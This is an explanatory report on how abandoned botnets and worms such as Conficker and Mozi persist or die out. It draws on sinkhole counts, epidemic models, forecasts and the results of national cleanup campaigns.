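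5. Check the date, and compare the figure only with others that investigators obtained in the same way. Sekoia's daily count is from April 2024, before the cleanup began, and the company does not appear to have published a comparable one since.

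## Measuring how fast an abandoned infection dies out

Estimating how fast an infection is dying out requires several years of counts made in the same way. Few abandoned infections have such a record, but Conficker does in its sinkhole logs. Asghari and colleagues used these logs to measure its decline in 62 countries up to September 2014. Anyone can extend their rates into a forecast and compare it with later counts.

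### How Conficker spread and lost its makers

In October 2008, a month before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the flaw that the worm used. In January 2009 about a third of computers still lacked the patch. The first version spread only over the network, to unpatched computers that were not behind a firewall. A second version, released on 29 December 2008, also copied itself onto USB drives and into shared folders with weak passwords. It tried 243 common passwords, according to eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*.

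These new routes let Conficker infect patched computers too. Patrick Runald, a researcher at the security firm Websense who helped with several cleanups, recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Thoughts from a security researcher on Conficker* that many users had their computers reinfected after installing the patch. He found that the best way to clean a network was to shut the whole network down and clean the machines one by one. Conficker also disabled Windows updates, so infected computers stopped receiving Microsoft's automatic patches and removal tools.

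In March 2009 the Conficker Working Group twice made small mistakes in blocking the worm's domain names, which let the worm's creators send some machines the version that SRI called Conficker C. Those machines received their last known update, a fake antivirus program, on 9 April. The program cost $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it, according to Asghari and colleagues. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business in 2011, but by then the botnet had been idle for about two years.

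### Fitting a curve to the counts

The Delft researchers began with 41 countries in the OECD or the European Union. They added 23 others that ranked high for Conficker or for computers sending spam, and then dropped India and Malaysia. They divided each country's hourly count of addresses by its number of broadband subscribers to compare large countries with small ones.

In every country, the number of infections grew quickly, levelled off and then slowly fell, with most countries peaking around the end of 2010. The researchers think that Conficker ran out of vulnerable computers. That would explain why the countries where it grew fastest also tended to peak earliest. Neither patches nor arrests explain the turn, since Microsoft had released all the patches by early 2009 and the arrests came after the decline had begun.

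Security researchers often model worms with equations developed for infectious diseases. The basic version divides computers into susceptible, infected and recovered, and assumes they move from one group to the next at constant rates. Earlier studies had applied such models to the worms Code Red and Slammer, but with only a few weeks of data. Asghari and colleagues doubted that the rates would stay constant for six years. The basic model also assumes that a cleaned computer cannot catch the worm again, but companies were struggling with reinfections.

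More elaborate disease models drop some of these assumptions, but they have so many adjustable rates that quite different combinations fit the data equally well. This makes it hard to tell whether Germany cleans up faster than France, because the answer depends on which combination the software happens to pick, though it hardly matters for predicting the size of an outbreak. The researchers tried several of these models and got a worse fit in almost every country.

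They settled on a curve in two parts, which describes the counts without explaining them.

Before the peak (t < t_P): bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

From the peak onwards (t ≥ t_P): bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here t is time in weeks and bots(t) is the number of infections at time t. K is the ceiling that this number approaches as the infection grows, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the time when the number reaches half of K. The peak, at time t_P, has height H, which equals K / (1 + e^(−r(t_P − t₀))) so that the two parts of the curve meet. The decay rate γ (gamma) sets how fast the number falls after the peak.

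The first part of the curve is logistic growth, in which the infection grows in proportion to its size at first, then slows as fewer vulnerable computers remain. The second part is exponential decay, in which the infection shrinks by the same percentage every week. Exponential decay is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the counts for Russia, Belarus and Germany came close to one. The whole curve fitted well in all 62 countries, with R² (the share of the variation the model accounts for) between 0.95 and 1. But a good fit up to 2014 does not guarantee that the weekly percentage stays the same afterwards.

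### How fast Conficker declined

The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 a week. The paper describes the decline as a fixed percentage each day, but it multiplies γ by 52 to get a yearly figure, so the published rates must be weekly. At the median rate, the number of infections fell by 37% a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)). It fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries, where rates were around 0.005, and by more than 50% in the fastest.

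The rate γ measures the net decline in infections, although Asghari and colleagues call it a cleanup rate. Suppose a country has 1,000 infected computers, and in one week owners clean 20 of them while the worm infects 11 others. The cleanup rate is 2% a week, but the count falls by only 0.9%. Conficker could still spread throughout the period, so owners must have been removing it somewhat faster than the published rates.

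The countries differed much more in the height of their peaks, which ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. Some of this variation reflects how many people used Windows XP and Vista, the main systems that Conficker could infect. Two other national figures, the share of unlicensed software and an index of ICT development (covering internet access, use and skills), together accounted for 78% of the remaining variation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

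Unlicensed software was more strongly associated with the peak than ICT development was. Of two countries with the same ICT development, one with a piracy rate one standard deviation above the average had a peak 5.5 times as high as one with a rate one standard deviation below. The corresponding factor for low ICT development was 2.2. A likely reason for the link with piracy is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy. Turning off updates leaves the flaw unpatched and keeps out Microsoft's removal tool.

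Piracy and ICT development were both associated with the height of a country's peak, but countries with high peaks did not tend to have slow declines. Belarus had the fastest decline of all, although its peak was well above the median. The researchers conclude that these factors influenced the cleanup of Conficker as well as its spread, but they did not test either factor against the decay rate, so the conclusion about cleanup goes further than their analysis.

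Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's decay rate with how quickly people gave up old versions of Windows. From January 2011 to June 2013, Conficker declined more slowly in many countries than the market share of XP and Vista. If infected computers had been typical of old computers, replacement alone should have removed them at least as fast as XP and Vista lost market share. They infer that the owners of infected machines were less likely to upgrade. New infections among the remaining old computers could have had the same effect, and the decay rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

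### What national cleanup campaigns achieved

By late 2011 Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had anti-botnet programmes, in which internet providers warned customers with infected computers and helped them remove the malware. The German centre offered removal tools, an online forum and a call centre. The Delft researchers expected Conficker to decline faster in countries with such a programme, but found no sign that it did.

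The researchers used a rank-sum test, which orders the countries by decay rate and checks whether those with a programme cluster towards one end. The p-value was 0.54, so a difference at least as large as the one they saw would appear more than half the time even if the programmes had no effect. Only a handful of countries had a programme, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect, and the result does not show that the programmes were useless. Staff at the German centre told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

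The researchers checked whether the programmes had targeted the wrong networks, and found that in most of these countries most of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, the programmes' main target. They also asked participants in Germany and the Netherlands whether the programmes had left Conficker out, and learned that providers did receive the sinkhole data. The providers may not have acted on it, since a botnet without an operator looked harmless. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, has run a cleanup drive since 2013. In early 2019 Conficker was the third most common botnet family on Hong Kong's networks, with 565 addresses, but HKCERT did not name it as a target.

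Where providers did contact their customers, the results were often discouraging. Two North American companies told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari describes a provider that contacted the same customer 36 times. After each contact, the customer reported cleaning the computer, but the infection came back.

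Finland is the best evidence that repeatedly notifying owners works. It has had a national notification system since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low. Ilta-Sanomat's *Kaaos iski yllättäen* reports that in 2009 the national response team sent about 100,000 notices concerning some 25,000 Conficker infections, or about four for each infection. But Asghari told CIO that Norway and Sweden also kept the worm under control without a special programme, so Finland's low rates may be due as much to conditions it shares with its neighbours as to the notices.

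The Netherlands later set up AbuseHUB, a clearing house that collects data on infected machines and passes it to internet providers. Its members served over 90% of the Dutch broadband market. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), which the Dutch government commissioned, found the evidence of AbuseHUB's effect inconclusive. Cleanup was somewhat faster in the Netherlands than in comparable countries, but this was already true before AbuseHUB began operating. The country was also among the least infected from the start, so it had little room to rise in the researchers' rankings.

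Their counts also show how Conficker declined after the Delft study ended. The table gives the average number of addresses seen per day in 2014 and in the first eleven months of 2015, with countries grouped as in the evaluation.

| Country | Daily average, 2014 | Daily average, 2015 | Fall | Anti-botnet programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 39 | 15 | 62% | Long-standing |
| United Kingdom | 8,010 | 4,251 | 47% | None |
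| Netherlands | 609 | 400 | 34% | AbuseHUB |
| Italy | 32,270 | 21,740 | 33% | Recent |
| France | 8,840 | 6,035 | 32% | Recent |
| United States | 29,600 | 21,191 | 28% | Recent |
| Spain | 24,375 | 17,698 | 27% | Recent |

Finland's numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Among the other countries, the United Kingdom had the steepest fall even though it had no programme, and the Dutch fall was close to the Italian and French ones. This comparison is crude because the countries differ in many ways besides their programmes, but it supports the campaigns no more than the rank-sum test did.

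The campaigns probably made so little difference mainly because of scale. Van Eeten and colleagues cite data from Microsoft's removal tool suggesting that about 1% of Windows computers are infected at any moment, roughly a hundred times the number of customers the German and Spanish centres notified. Dutch providers had also been reluctant to contact anyone based on a single source, for fear of a false alarm. Some waited for two independent sources to list the same address, but an infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two, so this rule left most infections untreated. More data will not help much if providers do not act on it. Shadowserver was already sending free daily reports to more than 9,000 organisations in 2024.

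Defenders can remove an infection much faster if the malware accepts a command to delete itself. In 2019 French police took over the control servers of Retadup, a worm that spread on USB drives, and quickly cleaned more than 850,000 machines. Conficker's defenders cannot do the same because they lack the key for signing its updates. But the Retadup operation missed copies on flash drives and on computers without internet access. In 2024 unknown attackers re-registered the worm's old domain names, and the copies on infected drives now fetch new malware from them, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026). Copies that can restart the infection may therefore survive even when a sinkhole receives almost no traffic.

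### Forecasting the number left in 2026

If an infection shrinks by a constant percentage each week, the number of infected machines left after t weeks is N₀ × e^(−γt), where N₀ is the starting number and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The number halves every ln 2 / γ weeks, or about 0.693 / γ. This half-life is 77 weeks, about a year and a half, at the median rate of 0.009, and 139 weeks at a rate of 0.005.

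Asghari and colleagues put the number of machines infected with Conficker at nearly one million in late 2014. Late 2026 is 624 weeks later, or about eight half-lives at the median rate of 0.009 per week. The forecast is 1,000,000 × e^(−0.009 × 624), or about 3,600 machines. At 0.005 per week, it is about 44,000. If the number halved every year, only about 240 would remain. The forecasts differ this much because a small error in the weekly rate compounds over twelve years. Even at the median rate, the expected number would not drop below one until about 2044.

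Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* reports that the Conficker Working Group still counted more than 600,000 addresses about seven years after the outbreak. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* gives more than 700,000 at around the same time. In 2017 Rodney Joffe, who had led the working group, put the figure at about 600,000 in PC Authority's *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry*. The newest worldwide figure appears to be 500,000, an estimate that Ilta-Sanomat attributes to The New York Times in 2019. Shadowserver does not appear to have published a later total for Conficker.

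| Date | Forecast at 0.009 a week | Forecast at 0.005 a week | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 1,000,000 (start) | 1,000,000 (start) | Nearly 1 million (Asghari and colleagues) |
| Late 2015 | 626,000 | 771,000 | Over 600,000 (Graham Cluley); over 700,000 (DomainTools) |
| May 2017 | 320,000 | 530,000 | About 600,000 (PC Authority) |
| Mid-2019 | 120,000 | 300,000 | About 500,000 (Ilta-Sanomat) |
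| Late 2026 | 3,600 | 44,000 | None found |

The forecast is close for the first year and then too low. By 2019 the published figure was about four times what the median rate predicts, and well above the forecast for the slowest countries. The published figure fell by only about 5% a year from late 2015 to mid-2019. If that pace continued, some 340,000 machines would still be infected in late 2026, nearly a hundred times the median forecast.

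These later figures are much weaker evidence than the Delft study, because they are round numbers, they count addresses, and the reports do not give the collection period. Joffe also said that the number had stayed "pretty constant" for at least five years, with new infections replacing old ones. That cannot be right for the whole period, because the sinkhole counts were falling by about a third a year up to 2014 and were still falling in 2015. He may have been right about the years just before he spoke, and DomainTools had noticed earlier that traffic from infected machines had largely stopped dropping.

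Antivirus reports from the same years also suggest a slower decline. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 2.56 million detections for 2012 and 1.82 million for 2013. In 2016 and 2017 the company recorded more than 20,000 a month, with only small rises and dips. At the Delft study's median rate, monthly detections would have fallen by about 60% over those two years. But detections can hold steady while infections fall, if a few infected machines keep attacking protected neighbours.

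Detection counts are also easy to misreport. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017. Trend Micro gives almost the same number for 2012, and its monthly figures for 2017 are far too low to add up to that. The reporter seems to have given the 2012 total as the 2017 one, which would make it look as if Conficker had hardly declined.

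### Why a constant rate is too optimistic

Some infected computers are more likely to be cleaned than others. Some belong to people who will soon run an antivirus program or buy a new machine. Others have owners who ignore every warning, or no longer have anyone looking after them. As the first group is cleaned or replaced, the second makes up a growing share of the remaining infections, so the overall rate of decline falls even if no owner changes behaviour.

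Suppose that of one million infected machines, 800,000 disappear at a rate of 0.011 a week and 200,000 at 0.001. The average rate at the start is 0.009, the same as the Delft median. After one year about 641,000 machines remain, compared with 626,000 if every machine disappeared at 0.009. That difference is too small to detect in noisy sinkhole data. After five years about 200,000 remain, roughly twice as many as there would be if every machine had the same rate. After twelve years 108,000 remain instead of 3,600, and nearly all of them are from the slower group.

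When machines have different removal rates, the total always falls more slowly than it would if they all had the average rate, and the gap widens with time. The good fit of the Delft curves up to 2014 does not rule out such a mixture, because the machines with low removal rates may still have been too small a share of the total to change the shape of the curves.

Differences between countries are enough to produce this effect. If a third of the million machines were in countries with a rate of 0.005, a third in countries at 0.009, and a third in countries where the number halves every year, about 16,000 would remain in late 2026, even with a constant rate within each country. That is more than four times the forecast from the median, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining machines would be in the slow countries. A worldwide forecast should therefore project each country separately and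 add up the results, though this still misses differences between owners within a country.

Asghari told CIO that the people who still have Conficker "might remain infected forever". But slow owners may not be enough to explain the later figures. The mixture of 800,000 and 200,000 machines would have left about 215,000 infected in mid-2019, less than half the published estimate. Either the slow group was much larger than in this example, the later counts are not comparable with the Delft figures, or the worm was still infecting new machines almost as fast as owners removed it.

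## Telling whether the malware is still reproducing

The number of infected machines can hold steady because nobody cleans them and the same ones stay infected for years, or because the malware infects new machines as fast as owners clean old ones. A cleaned machine stays clean in the first case, but in the second it may be reinfected within days unless the owner also fixes the flaw that let the malware in.

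A total cannot distinguish these two cases, so investigators look for something that identifies individual machines. The PlugX worm sends no such identifier. Mozi and Hajime, another botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, are easier to study because each running copy generates its own ID. Growth is also good evidence of reproduction, because a group of surviving infections cannot grow unless the malware infects something new.

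### A model with reinfection

In the simplest model with reinfection, a machine is either infected or clean but vulnerable, and a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again. Let i be the infected share of these machines. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. The recovery rate δ (delta) is the share of infected machines that owners clean each day. As the infection spreads, more of the malware's attempts land on machines that already have it, and only a fraction 1 − i succeed. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

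di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

The infection is steady when new cases balance removals, which means β(1 − i) = δ. Solving for i gives the endemic level:

i* = 1 − δ/β

If β is smaller than δ, the formula gives a negative number, and the infection dies out. The point where the two rates are equal is the epidemic threshold.

Suppose each infected machine would infect 0.5 others a day and owners clean 40% of infected machines a day. The endemic level is then 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%. If owners clean a tenth faster, at 44% a day, the level drops to 12%, which is two-fifths fewer infections. For malware that spreads ten times as fast, the same increase in cleaning would lower the level only from 92% to about 91%.

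White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, used a model of this kind to explain the viruses that spread on floppy disks. They simulated 100 machines with a transmission rate five times the recovery rate. At that ratio, the formula gives a plateau of 80 infected machines. When they set the transmission rate 10% below the recovery rate, the virus infected a few machines and died out.

The three researchers worked at IBM and had six years of incident records covering several hundred thousand PCs. The Form virus behaved much as the model predicts. It appeared in 1990, rose steadily during 1992 and 1993, and levelled off by the end of 1994. Two other viruses declined because one of the rates changed. Stoned could copy itself only to disks in a computer's first drive, and it had started on 5.25-inch disks, so it had fewer chances to spread as manufacturers switched that drive to the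 3.5-inch size. Jerusalem, a file infector, often stopped Windows from starting, which forced users to get rid of it even if they did not know they had a virus. White and colleagues doubt that antivirus software caused these declines, because even older programs detected all the common viruses, some of which were still increasing.

### When new vulnerable devices keep arriving

The basic model keeps the number of vulnerable machines fixed, but people throw devices away and connect others. If owners connect 10 vulnerable devices a day, and each stays in use and unpatched for 1,000 days on average, there will be about 10,000 of them at any time. This number, V, includes both clean and infected devices.

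For a worm that tries random addresses, β depends on V, because an infected device finds twice as many victims when there are twice as many to find. So β = bV, where b is the daily chance that one infected device infects one particular clean device. Multiplying the endemic level by V gives the number of infected devices:

I* = V − δ/b

With the rates from the first example and 10,000 devices, δ/b is 8,000 and the worm settles at 2,000 infections. If owners start connecting 11 vulnerable devices a day instead of 10, an increase of 10%, V eventually rises to 11,000 and infections rise by 50%, to 3,000.

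If the supply stops, V shrinks by about 0.1% a day. After about seven months it falls below 8,000, and the worm can no longer sustain itself. The count falls throughout those months, even though the worm is still infecting devices every day. A declining count therefore doesn't show that malware has stopped reproducing. Conficker's steady decline up to 2014 would fit a worm that was still spreading among a shrinking number of old computers.

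### Mozi two years after its shutdown

Mozi can reproduce without an operator or a server. An infected device tries other addresses and sends its attack as soon as one answers. If the attack works, the victim downloads the malware from the device that attacked it. Any devices that missed the August 2023 shutdown update could therefore keep infecting others.

Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie* (2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, measured what remained of the botnet. They collected four sets of data:

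- About 2,300 otherwise unused addresses answered connection attempts for ten months, which prompted infected devices to send their attacks. The researchers call this a reactive telescope.
- A passive telescope of about 65,000 addresses recorded incoming traffic for ten months without answering it.
- A scraper on a single computer crawled Mozi's peer-to-peer network every five minutes for about four months.
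- A downloader fetched malware from the infected devices and obtained 413 samples of Mozi.

Researchers found an average of 12,501 Mozi-infected hosts a day in 2025, with no clear decline. Nearly all of them were probably trying to spread. Of the hosts the scraper found, 172,706 never contacted the reactive telescope, but all except 6,065 of these sent packets to the larger passive one. This is good evidence of scanning, but it doesn't prove that Mozi did all of it, because some of the packets may have come from other malware behind the same address.

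Nobody seems to be maintaining the malware. The researchers unpacked 347 samples and sorted them into five variants, all of which circulated throughout the study. The devices kept sharing the same five configuration files, which carry the operator's orders, and no new ones appeared. The two most common files still direct devices to report to a website that is apparently offline. However, whoever holds the signing keys might be able to revive the botnet.

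The newest flaw that Mozi attacks has a catalogue number from 2022, a year after its creators were arrested. Mohammed and colleagues take the absence of anything newer as a sign that development has stopped, but they don't explain how this attack got into the program. Flaws sometimes get their catalogue numbers long after attackers begin using them, so it is more likely that the creators added the attack before their arrest than that an unknown programmer added it afterwards and then left.

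### From daily counts to new infections

Mozi chooses a new ID each time it starts on a device. Mohammed and colleagues found that these IDs lasted a median of 10.4 hours. A few lasted for months, which raised the mean to 48.8 hours.

These lifetimes give a rough figure for how many new IDs appear each day. An infection that lasts 48 hours from noon on Monday will appear in the counts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. In general, one that starts at a random time and lasts L days appears in L + 1 daily counts on average. If A infections start each day, the daily count D is

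D = A × (L + 1)

The mean lifetime is 48.8 hours, or 2.03 days, so A is 12,501 / 3.03, or about 4,100 a day. Using the median instead would wrongly give 8,700, because the median does not account for the long-lived IDs that make up much of each day's count.

The study's daily count can be checked against its other figures. Mohammed and colleagues report that 339,604 IDs were 96.87% of the network, which implies a total of about 350,600, or roughly 3,000 new IDs a day over four months. This estimate should differ somewhat from the daily count, because the IDs came from the scraper and the daily count also includes hosts that only the telescope saw.

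Böck, Sundermann and colleagues provide a better test in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023). They crawled both Mozi and Hajime from July 2022 to February 2023, counted new IDs directly and measured their lifetimes.

| | Hajime, 2022–23 | Mozi, 2022–23 | Mozi, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily count | 22,249 IDs | 25,774 IDs | 12,501 hosts |
| Median lifetime of an ID | 5.6 hours | 7.3 hours | 10.4 hours |
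| Mean lifetime of an ID | 96.7 hours | 41.1 hours | 48.8 hours |
| New IDs per day, from the formula | 4,400 | 9,500 | 4,100 |
| New IDs per day, from ID counts | 9,822 | 12,141 | About 3,000 |

The formula's result is about a fifth too low for Mozi in 2022 and 2023, and less than half the true figure for Hajime. A probable reason is that Böck and colleagues measured each lifetime from the first sighting to the last. A device that fell silent for three days was missing from three daily counts, but those days were still included in its lifetime. The estimate of 4,100 for 2025 could be too high or too low, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "a few thousand a day".

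### Restarts that look like new infections

Many of these new IDs belong to devices that already had Mozi. On most devices, Mozi copies itself into the folders that hold startup programs, so it comes back after a restart and picks a new ID. This looks like one infection ending and another beginning to a researcher who tracks IDs. About 8,400 infected routers, each restarting every two days on average, could produce 4,100 new IDs a day without infecting any other device.

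Böck and colleagues think restarts explain most of the turnover they saw. They recorded 2.56 million Mozi IDs on 920,000 addresses, or nearly three IDs per address. New IDs appeared almost as fast as old ones disappeared, and the daily number of Mozi IDs fell by an average of only 1.3 a day over eight months. In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues found that devices serving copies of Mozi stayed active for 8.7 days on average, far longer than a typical ID. This is what we would expect if the same devices kept coming back under new IDs, though the comparison is loose because the researchers left out devices they had seen only once.

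Unlike Mozi, Hajime cannot survive a restart. A restarted device is clean and rejoins the botnet only if another infected device attacks it again. If restarts cause most of Hajime's turnover too, most of its 9,822 new IDs a day are real infections, though many are of devices it had infected before. Hajime had received no update since 2018, but its population fell by only 11.5 IDs a day. It is a much clearer case of malware at an endemic level than Mozi, because without constant reinfection it would soon have disappeared.

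The best evidence that Mozi still infects new devices is its growth in some networks. The worldwide number of infections hardly changed in 2022 and 2023, but the number in several providers' networks rose sharply without any new method of attack. In one Indian network, the first rise came when infected devices appeared in a block of addresses where Böck and colleagues had seen none before. They suggest that the provider had changed its network and exposed vulnerable devices to the internet. The networks with large rises often had several infections per address, so the researchers also suspect that one infected device can attack its neighbours when many customers share a public address.

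In September 2025, infections rose in Pakistan. Mohammed and colleagues traced most of the increase to one provider, Cyber Internet Services, where the number of attacking addresses went from 4 to 1,014. The count for the country's most affected network hardly changed. In the networks where infections grew, an attack on one family of Netgear routers became dominant, so a likely cause is that many of these routers became reachable at about the same time. They suggest that older or end-of-life devices had come online. If so, these devices are a real example of the model's supply of new vulnerable devices.

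They also say they have ruled out a change in how the provider assigns addresses, because the number of IDs per address stayed steady. But their published ratios stop in mid-July 2025, more than six weeks before the increase, and so can't show what happened in September. The change in the type of attack is better evidence, because giving the same infected devices new addresses would not have caused it.

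### Did Mozi grow back?

Mozi may have been nearly destroyed in 2023 and then spread again, or the shutdown may never have reached most of its devices. Mohammed and colleagues report 12,501 hosts a day in 2025, about 40% fewer than the 20,672 different addresses a day that Böck and colleagues recorded earlier, although the two teams' instruments also differed. Mohammed and colleagues instead compare their figure with Böck and colleagues' estimate of about 17,000 and call the two in line, suggesting little change, but that estimate is of how many bots were active at the same time.

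*Threat Report H2 2023* (ESET, 2023) reports a much larger drop at the time of the shutdown. ESET runs honeypots, computers that pose as vulnerable devices to attract attacks. The number of Mozi addresses they recorded fell by 89% within a few days in August 2023. Nearly all Mozi devices scan for victims, so if the shutdown had missed most of them, the honeypots should still have been receiving their attacks. The second explanation is therefore hard to believe.

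If 89% of the 20,672 daily addresses had disappeared, about 2,300 would have been left. To reach 12,501 by the spring of 2025, Mozi would have had to grow more than fivefold in 19 months. A worm could grow that much in days if enough vulnerable devices were available, but the shutdown update had also reduced their number by closing several ways into each device it reached. Those devices would have been largely protected until someone reset them, so Mozi would have depended on devices that had lost this protection or never had it.

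The update probably could not spread by itself. Its sender transmitted it eight times to every available bot, according to ESET, but a device that applied it lost its networking functions and could not pass it on. Devices that were off or unreachable at the time may have missed the update and could later have started the regrowth. If the update could not spread by itself, that would also explain why it is not among the five configuration files still in circulation.

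The location of the infections also suggests regrowth. In 2022 and 2023 Greece had the fourth-largest number of Mozi infections, with a peak of 2,090, and Pakistan was not among the ten most affected countries, so it had at most 69. In 2025 Greece was no longer in the top ten. One Pakistani network alone had about 2,000 attacking addresses even before the September increase. Some of those addresses may be double counted, and some of the devices could have caught Mozi in the six months before the shutdown. Even so, survivors from the old population could hardly have produced such a different distribution across countries.

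Counts from early 2024 would show whether the number of infections fell to a few thousand and then climbed. ESET's report ends in November 2023, and Mohammed and colleagues began measuring in March 2025. Until someone finds counts from between those dates, regrowth from a small remnant is the better explanation, but nobody can say how fast it happened or whether it has finished.

Mozi may have been declining before the shutdown. ESET counted almost 500,000 new bots in the first four months of 2022, 383,000 in the next four, and 289,000 in the last four. But Böck and colleagues found a nearly constant population during much of that year. Both findings could be right if ESET counted each address only the first time it appeared. As ESET's list of known addresses grew, a larger share of the infected devices would already have been on it, so the count of "new" bots would have fallen even if the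 population stayed constant.

### Whether uneven networks keep weak malware alive

The model with a single transmission rate does not easily explain why so many old viruses stayed rare for years without dying out. In that model, 1% of machines stay infected only if the transmission rate is almost exactly 1% higher than the recovery rate. One virus might have rates that close by chance, but hundreds are unlikely to.

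Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), looked for the answer in the network over which a virus spreads. They began with reports on 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many strains vanished within two months. After that, the number of survivors fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infect documents or the startup area of a disk, and six to nine months for file infectors. They lasted this long even though antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. These lifetimes are probably underestimates, because Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani included only strains that appeared and disappeared within those four years. They left out any virus that lasted longer, and those viruses would be the most relevant to abandoned malware.

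They argued that email viruses spread over a scale-free network, in which most machines have few links and a small number have a great many. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which an infected machine infects a neighbour over one link, divided by the recovery rate. If every machine has k links, an infection needs λ to be above 1/k to survive. When the number of links varies, their equations lead to a different threshold:

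λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square, which gives great weight to the best-connected machines. Suppose 99% of machines have 5 links and 1% have 500. The average is about 10. If every machine had 10 links, the threshold would be 0.1, but on this uneven network it is 0.004, about 25 times lower. It is lower because the well-connected machines catch the virus again soon after someone cleans them and pass it back to many others.

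In the scale-free network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls to zero. Any virus can then persist, however weakly it spreads. For small λ, the infected share is approximately

ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(mλ))

where m is half the average number of links. With an average of six links, an even network would have a threshold of about 0.17. On the scale-free network, a virus with λ = 0.1 survives on about 7% of machines, and one with λ = 0.05 on about 0.25%. Viruses with a wide range of spreading rates would therefore survive at very low levels, without any fine balance between transmission and recovery.

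The result depends on how uneven the network is. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the usual threshold returns when the number of links per machine has an effective limit. Their argument covers networks in which the share of machines with k links falls as k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, they report that the difference from an even network disappears once γ exceeds 4. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds may be very low but cannot be zero.

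Other researchers questioned whether the model matches how viruses spread. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) objected that the model's network never changes after it is built, whereas people make and lose contacts during the months a virus survives. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, examined real address books at a large computer installation and pointed out that the links between people have a direction. If your address is in my address book, a virus can spread from me to you, but it can spread directly back only if my address is in yours.

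In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White explained the rarity of most viruses differently. They argued that many known viruses were below the threshold, and that those above it spread slowly because people exchanged software mainly with a few others. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* criticises their early work for assuming that every machine has equal contact with every other, which is not true of real networks. The objection is fair for the simplest version of their model, but less so for the later version, which includes local exchange. Neither version explains why a virus below the threshold would survive for years. The scale-free model has the advantage of explaining such long survival.

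The assumption that every machine is equally likely to contact every other is more realistic for worms that scan the internet than it was for malware spread by floppy disk or email. Mozi and Hajime try addresses across most of the internet and need no earlier link to the victim, so a few well-connected machines help them less. Devices behind shared addresses are an exception, because infected neighbours can reach them more easily than outsiders can.

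Mozi's network is very uneven, but devices use it to exchange addresses and orders, not to infect one another. Each device keeps a list of 128 others and drops those that stop answering, so the ones that stay online longest appear on the most lists. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that were active throughout their measurements, and 71% of the others had listed at least one of them. They expect that removing such devices could badly disrupt the botnet. Removing them might well make new orders harder to deliver, but infected devices could still scan for victims and send them the malware directly.

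The researchers could not identify these 83 devices, and some may not be infected. Computers that other researchers use to pose as Mozi bots would also stay online for months and appear on many lists. Mohammed and colleagues argue that almost all the hosts they found are real infections because almost all of them scan, but 6,065 hosts never scanned, and those could easily include all 83 devices.

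## Finding the machines that keep it alive

Sinkholes and crawlers give investigators lists of internet addresses, but an address rarely shows whether the device using it is a laptop, a router or a hospital scanner. The Delft researchers, for example, could not say what Mozi's 83 most persistent devices were. To identify a device, an investigator has to combine its address with other clues, such as who owns the address, the software name included in the device's requests, and the services it offers to the internet.

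### How investigators traced 344 hospital computers

*Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes such a search in 2009. Members of the Conficker Working Group had written a program to intercept the signals that infected computers sent every 24 to 48 hours. By chance, Rodney Joffe and a researcher from the Georgia Institute of Technology noticed a distinctive address, which turned out to belong to a medical centre. The address and an unusual browser name pointed to one equipment vendor, and the investigators found 344 infected computers running its products. They first took these for scanners, but Joffe later concluded that they were workstations and other parts of the systems hospitals use to store and view scans.

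The vendor told Joffe that the computers ran an unpatched version of Windows and should never have been on a local network. The investigators kept watching, and when nothing changed they telephoned the hospitals' chief information officers. None of the hospitals they reached had heard about the problem from the vendor. Most of these hospitals then removed the worm, but about 50 of the 344 computers were still sending its signals in June 2009.

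The cleanup rate of roughly 85% was far higher than internet providers usually achieved with their customers, probably because each call reached someone with the authority to act. But Joffe believed that firewalls were hiding other infected computers on the same networks.

### Medical equipment that only the vendor can patch

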